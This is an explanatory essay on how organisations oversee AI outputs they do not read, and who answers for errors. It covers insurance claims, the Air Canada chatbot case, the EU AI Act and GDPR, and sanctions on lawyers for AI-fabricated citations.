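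Trainees shouldn't learn the work mainly from the AI they will oversee. Some of the tutors enjoyed learning from the assistant's answers, but Faas, Dargasz and colleagues warn that this can make overseers less able to judge the AI independently. An officer who learned from the software's summaries what a reasonable claim looks like would probably miss the same problems the software misses.

### Are the new jobs better?

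Armstrong and Shah found that some jobs created by generative AI consist of tedious review, while others involve the more skilled work of interpreting information and solving problems. Employers therefore have some choice over whether to give AI the repetitive work that staff dislike, or to give it the interesting work and leave people to check the results.

The work-design studies contain more evidence that oversight is dull. Workshop participants felt bored, tired and useless, and some were willing to finish checking in their free time because they felt responsible for the grades. The tutors could choose which chats to read and still found the work repetitive, so reading fewer outputs doesn't by itself make oversight interesting. But they had enough freedom and a manageable workload, and their questionnaires showed no clear difference in stimulation between oversight and the rest of their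 tutoring.

The redesign also risks making the work too intense. The claims officer used to have easy claims between the hard ones. Now every claim that reaches her is large, contradictory or likely to end in a refusal. If the insurer uses the time saved to double her escalated claims, she will have sixty difficult decisions a day, which would take ten hours at the old pace. She might want to leave that job even if she finds it less dull than reading 120 summaries.

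Most of this evidence comes from students and tutors who oversaw AI briefly or for a few hours a week, so we can learn little from it about people who decide when to trust AI as their main job. But the tutors' experience suggests one inexpensive improvement. When an officer's audit leads the insurer to change a rule, someone should tell her what changed and how many wrong payments it has prevented.

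## Who answers for an output that nobody read?

Suppose the home insurer's software misreads a $410 receipt as $41 and pays the customer $41. The claim was under $500 and matched the outage record, so the rule allowed the payment without an officer seeing it. When the customer complains, someone will ask who is responsible. That could mean who pays for the harm, who failed in a professional duty, or who could have prevented the mistake, and these may be different people.

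| Question | An officer read the claim and approved it | The insurer paid it under a rule |
|---|---|---|
| Who pays? | The insurer | The insurer |
| Who is professionally at fault? | The officer, if a careful reader would have noticed | Possibly whoever set the rule, or ignored signs that it was failing |
| Who could have prevented it? | The officer, by comparing the payment with the receipt | The head of claims, by adding an automatic comparison; the auditor, by reporting earlier misreadings; the supplier, by fixing the software |

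The insurer owes the customer the missing $369 either way, because the policy covers the food. It may be able to recover money from the software's supplier, but that doesn't affect the customer's claim.

The kind of fault does change when nobody reads each output. An officer who overlooks a misread receipt has made a mistake about one claim. A head of claims who accepts a 1% error rate has decided in advance that about one customer in a hundred will get the wrong amount, without knowing which. That can be reasonable if customers can easily get errors corrected. It is much harder to defend if audits turned up misread receipts for months and nobody changed the rule.

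### The Air Canada chatbot

In November 2022, after his grandmother died, Jake Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares for bereaved travellers. The chatbot told him he could buy a ticket and apply for the reduction within 90 days. It also linked to a page with the airline's real policy, which ruled out refunds after travel. Moffatt relied on the chatbot's answer, but Air Canada refused him the reduction.

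In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which decides small claims, ordered the airline to pay about C$812, including C$650.88 in damages. Air Canada had argued that it wasn't liable for what its chatbot told customers. Tribunal member Christopher Rivers took this as a claim that the chatbot was a separate legal entity, and called it "a remarkable submission". He held the airline responsible for everything on its website and saw no reason why a customer should check one part of the site against another.

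Rivers held Air Canada liable for negligent misrepresentation. A company owes its customers reasonable care to make sure that what it tells them is accurate, and Rivers found that Air Canada had not taken it. The ruling made the airline pay without naming any employee at fault.

Under a test of reasonable care, a company could defend a decision to trust AI by offering its audits and error rates as evidence that it had been careful. Nobody knows whether that defence would have worked for Air Canada, because the airline gave the tribunal no information about the nature of its chatbot. The ruling also doesn't bind other courts. Reasonable care is no defence to a debt, so the insurer owes its customer $369 however good its audits are.

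### Does the EU AI Act require someone to read every output?

The EU AI Act, a 2024 regulation, reserves its most detailed duties for "high-risk" systems, such as those that screen job applicants, score people's credit or price life and health insurance. Claims for spoiled food aren't on the list. Under the European Commission's draft guidelines, an organisation can't avoid these duties by adding a reviewer, because human involvement has no effect on whether a system counts as high-risk, according to Arthur Cox's *EU AI Act Commission Draft Guidelines High-Risk AI Systems*.

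The European Commission's *Article 14* gives the text on human oversight, as amended in July 2026. Providers, the companies that develop these systems, must design them so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the overseers must be able to:

- understand what the system can and can't do, and monitor it for faults and unexpected results;
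- remain aware that people tend to rely on its output automatically or too much, which the Act calls automation bias;
- interpret the output correctly;
- decide in any particular situation not to use the system, or to disregard, override or reverse its output;
- intervene, or bring the system to a safe halt.

Nothing in this list requires a person to read each output. The fifth paragraph of the article is good evidence that the omission is deliberate. It covers systems that identify people remotely from biometric data such as their faces, and there nobody may act on a match until at least two competent people have separately verified it. That paragraph would be largely redundant if the rest of Article 14 already required someone to check everything. (Even this duty has exceptions for police, migration, border and asylum work, where EU or national law considers it disproportionate.)

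So an organisation could probably accept a class of high-risk outputs unread and still comply with Article 14, though no court has ruled on this. But the power to override the system "in any particular situation" is of little use if nobody hears about the situation. An organisation that relied on this reading would need working escalation rules and a way for the people affected to have a person consider their case.

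The reference to over-reliance is weaker than it may look, because providers only have to enable overseers to stay aware of the tendency, and awareness does little to prevent it. In the Joint Research Centre's experiment, a warning didn't stop recruiters and bankers from following a discriminatory AI. The provider designs the screen, but the employer controls the main causes of over-reliance, which are how many cases each reviewer gets and how long she has for them.

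The European Commission's *Article 26* sets out the employer's duties. A "deployer", an organisation that uses a high-risk system, must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. It must also monitor the system, suspend it if it appears to present a serious enough risk, and keep the logs it controls for at least six months. Beyond these duties, it may organise its staff as it likes. The article does not limit a reviewer's caseload, although a regulator could argue that someone with fifteen seconds for each decision lacks "the necessary support".

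None of these duties applies yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but an amending law that took effect six days earlier postponed them, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026). The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* now gives start dates of 2 December 2027 for the listed high-risk uses and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products, which include medical devices such as breast-screening software.

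### When software decides alone

An older European rule limits decisions made without human involvement. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The right does not apply if the decision is necessary for a contract with the person, a law authorises it, or the person has explicitly consented. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the organisation must at least let the person obtain human intervention, express their view and contest the decision. A law that authorises automated decisions must contain its own safeguards.

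A company that has an employee click "approve" to avoid Article 22 is taking a risk, given the EU Court of Justice's judgment in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023). A lender had refused a woman a loan after receiving negative information about her from SCHUFA, a German credit agency. SCHUFA told her the score but, citing trade secrecy, would not reveal its factors or their weights, and said that the lenders made the actual decisions. The German court had found that a low score led banks to refuse a loan in almost all cases. On those facts, the Court of Justice held that calculating the score was itself the automated decision, and that Article 22 prohibits such decisions unless an exception applies.

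The court was worried that if only the bank's refusal counted as a decision, the agency wouldn't have to explain the score, and the bank couldn't explain it because it didn't have the information. That reasoning concerns two separate companies, so it doesn't directly settle what happens when one insurer's software recommends and its own officer approves. But the court looked at what determined the outcome, and an officer who approves 120 summaries without opening them has very little influence on it. PANELFIT's *Right to obtain human intervention on the part of the controller*, guidance from an EU-funded research project, similarly calls for a reviewer with the authority and capability to change the decision. To show that its officers had really reviewed the claims, the insurer would need a record of what they examined.

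German law comes close to approving the design described for the claims officer. Section 37 of the Federal Data Protection Act allows fully automated decisions on insurance claims when the customer gets what they asked for. It also allows some automated decisions under fixed medical fee scales, but the insurer must then offer human intervention if it doesn't grant the request in full. An insurer can therefore pay a sound claim without anyone reading it, but needs another legal basis to refuse one automatically. The software treated the $41 payment as an approval, but the customer had asked for $410, so the request wasn't granted in full.

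The Commission has proposed rewriting Article 22. But in March 2026, a draft from the Council, where the member states' governments negotiate, appeared to drop the change, according to *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) by EDRi, a network of digital rights groups.

### What lawyers must read for themselves

A home insurer can decide which claims to pay without anyone reading them. A lawyer has less freedom to leave work unread, because many of a lawyer's duties are personal and the firm can't reassign them.

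The American Bar Association (ABA) issued its main guidance on generative AI, Formal Opinion 512, in July 2024. The opinion allows lawyers, in some cases, to trust a class of AI outputs without checking each one. How much they must verify depends on the tool and the task. A lawyer may need to review less when using a tool built for legal work, or for a discrete task such as generating ideas, especially if earlier experience with the tool gives a reasonable basis for relying on it. The opinion gives the example of a lawyer who uses AI to summarise many long contracts. If she has tested the tool on a smaller set by hand and found the summaries accurate, she doesn't necessarily have to read the rest.

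The National Law Review's *American Bar Association and Mississippi Bar Are Giving Lawyers Flawed AI Guidance* (2026) criticizes both parts of this guidance. It argues that tools change constantly, so experience from last month may not apply to today's version. It also objects that the contract example leaves out the stakes, the consequences of missing a clause, and whether the tested contracts resembled the rest. The article would let lawyers rely on summaries only if the test was recent and covered the same tool, workflow and kind of document.

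The criticism of the contract example is fair. A lawyer who checks 50 of 1,000 contract summaries and finds no errors can be 95% confident only that the error rate is below about 6%, so as many as 55 of the other 950 could still be wrong. That may be acceptable for deciding which contracts to read first, but not if one overlooked clause could sink the client's purchase of a company. This risk is a reason to check a larger and better-chosen sample, but it doesn't show that a lawyer must read all 1,000 contracts.

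Citations are different. The article quotes a Stanford finding that leading legal research tools "hallucinate between 17% and 33% of the time". Those tools are old and current ones are probably much better, but small risks still add up over a brief with many citations, as they do over the fields of an invoice. Checking whether a case exists is also cheap. Suppose the check takes $25 of a lawyer's time and always exposes a fake, and a missed fake leads to a $10,000 fine. The check then pays for itself if more than one citation in 400 is invented, even without counting harm to the client.

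Courts have fined lawyers for filing material that AI made up. In *Mata v. Avianca* (2023), a federal judge in New York imposed a $5,000 penalty on two lawyers and their firm over cases that ChatGPT had invented. One of the lawyers had signed the papers without reading the cases his colleague cited. In *Noland v. Land of the Free* (2025), a California appeals court fined a lawyer $10,000 for a brief in which 21 of 23 quotations from cases were fabricated. He had written a draft, had ChatGPT improve it, and filed the result without reading it through. The court refused to award legal fees to the other side, partly because that side's lawyers hadn't noticed the fakes either. JD Supra's *California Takes Significant Step Forward to Regulate the Use of AI* counts hundreds of such cases across the United States.

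California has since turned the lesson of *Noland* into general rules. The state bar replaced its 2023 advice with *Practical Guidance for the Use of Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2026), which also covers AI agents. Under the new guidance, no court paper should contain a citation that the responsible lawyer hasn't personally read and verified, according to Wilson Elser's *California State Bar Issues 2026 Ethics Guidance on AI Use* (2026). The legislature then passed SB 574, which contains a similar rule, with no votes against. Farella Braun + Martel's *SB 574 Advances* (2026) notes a late amendment from "the" responsible attorney to "an" attorney, so presumably any lawyer responsible for a filing can do the reading. The governor signed the bill on 30 September, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to *What California SB 574 Means for Attorneys Drafting Briefs with GenAI*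 (2026), an article by the legal software company TypeLaw.

The bill requires only "reasonable steps" to verify the accuracy of other AI-generated material, according to the California Courts Newsroom's *California lawmakers pass bill governing lawyers' use of AI* (2026). Sampling could count as a reasonable step for contract summaries, though nobody can be sure until a court or the bar decides a case. The bill also forbids lawyers to delegate the practice of law to generative AI.

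Some legal work can go ahead without a lawyer reading it first. In February 2026 the Oregon State Bar considered whether firms may let autonomous agents talk to prospective clients, and answered "Yes, qualified", according to NWSidebar's *New Oregon State Bar Opinion on Using AI Agents for Client Intake* (2026). Firms must, among other things, understand how the agent works and protect confidential information. A law firm can therefore redesign its intake and document review far more freely than its court filings.

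### Keeping a person in place to take the blame

Personal duties make sense when the person can carry them out. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish studied cases where people couldn't. Her paper *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019) describes how blame for a failure can fall on a human operator who had little control over the automated system. The term comes from the crumple zone of a car, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. In a *moral crumple zone*, the operator takes the blame, which protects the reputation of the technology and the company behind it.

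In 2018, for example, one of Uber's self-driving test cars hit and killed a woman pushing a bicycle across a road in Arizona. The safety operator had been looking at a phone and later pleaded guilty to endangerment. Prosecutors had already decided not to charge Uber, which settled with the victim's family. Federal investigators blamed the operator's inattention but also criticised Uber for failing to guard against operators becoming complacent. The operator was at fault, but Uber was better placed to prevent the crash because it could have changed the conditions for every operator.

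The writer Cory Doctorow argues, more harshly, that some employers want this arrangement. Automation theory calls a person assisted by a machine a centaur, and Doctorow uses *reverse centaur* for a person who assists a machine and works at its pace. One example is a hospital that dismisses most of its radiologists and keeps a few to approve the AI's readings at high speed. If the AI misses a tumour, the radiologist's signature is on the report, so in Doctorow's view the hospital is paying the radiologist partly to take the blame.

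Outsiders can't easily tell whether a particular hospital intends this. They can more easily judge whether the reviewer had the time and information to catch the error. An officer who has to approve thirty claims an hour and sees only the software's summary can't catch a misread receipt. Putting her name on the approval makes her look responsible without making the payment more likely to be correct.

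Ben Green, who studies government algorithms, makes a related argument to lawmakers. *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022) examined 41 policies and found that they relied on people to do things the evidence suggests they mostly can't do, such as spotting an algorithm's mistakes. Green argues that such rules also make it easier for an agency to adopt a flawed system, because officials can point to the person in the loop, and that they shift responsibility from the agency and its supplier to front-line staff. In IAPP's *EU AI Act shines light on human oversight needs*, the economist Johannes Walter likewise complains that too many people treat human oversight as a panacea.

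Green would require an agency to justify using the algorithm at all and to show evidence that the proposed oversight works. The public would then review and approve the plan. The first two requirements would suit a company too, but insurers have no equivalent of public approval, so a regulator would have to take that role.

The evidence on approval prompts and missed errors supports Green's premise, but it doesn't follow that people should leave the process. The Alibaba worker who found the missing 55 yuan was able to check the order and refund the money. There is also a good reason to name a person, though choosing the right one is difficult. As *Better together* explains in an analysis of the AI Act, human oversight can place accountability with people because an AI system has no legal liability of its own.

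### Can responsibility move to whoever set the rule?

A written rule can do that. Suppose the head of claims signs a document that sets the $500 limit, records the tolerated error rate and the audit results behind it, and names who can suspend payments. When someone discovers the $41 payment, the document shows that no officer had the chance to read the claim because the head of claims had decided that none should. A sensible division of authority would also let officers stop the system and have auditors report to someone other than the head of claims, who then couldn't easily blame officers or auditors for a limit they had warned about.

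This only works if the person who signs had a real choice. If the board has already promised investors that software will pay three-quarters of claims, the head of claims may just be taking the blame for the board's decision. A written threshold could also be used as evidence against the insurer. If a customer's lawyer found a memo in which the insurer accepted a 1% error rate, the insurer would have to explain why that was reasonable.

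The law allows parts of this arrangement. Opinion 512 lets lawyers rely on a tested class of summaries, and section 37 lets German insurers grant claims automatically. The AI Act puts its main oversight duties on providers and deployers, which are usually organisations, rather than on the individual overseer. None of these rules makes a documented threshold a complete defence if someone is harmed.

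In *Johnson v. Dunn* (2025), a federal judge in Alabama publicly reprimanded three lawyers and removed them from the case after invented citations appeared in two filings. One of the three had put his name to the filings without reviewing them. The judge didn't sanction their firm, finding that it had acted reasonably to prevent such misconduct. The firm had a policy restricting AI research, which one of the lawyers had broken. Its written rules protected it and left the individual lawyers with the blame. That seems fair when a rule forbids something and someone does it anyway, but it would be unfair if the rule were to check everything and the employer allowed no time for checking.

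Some liability insurers are narrowing their cover for AI, while others are widening it. In January 2026, Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for American insurers, introduced optional general liability clauses that exclude claims arising from generative AI. A company whose insurer adopts them may itself have to pay for a chatbot's mistakes, whatever its audits show.

Other insurers sell cover based on measured performance. In May 2025 the Financial Times reported on a policy from the start-up Armilla, backed by insurers at Lloyd's of London. Armilla first assesses an AI system, and the policy can pay out if the system later performs worse than expected. In the newspaper's example, a chatbot's accuracy falls from 95% to 85%. This is the nearest thing to an insurer accepting a documented error rate, because failure is judged against the results of the initial tests. The company would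 presumably still bear the cost of errors within the original 5%. The policy also wouldn't protect an officer from her employer, so she would still want the claims rule, and the name of the person who approved it, in writing.
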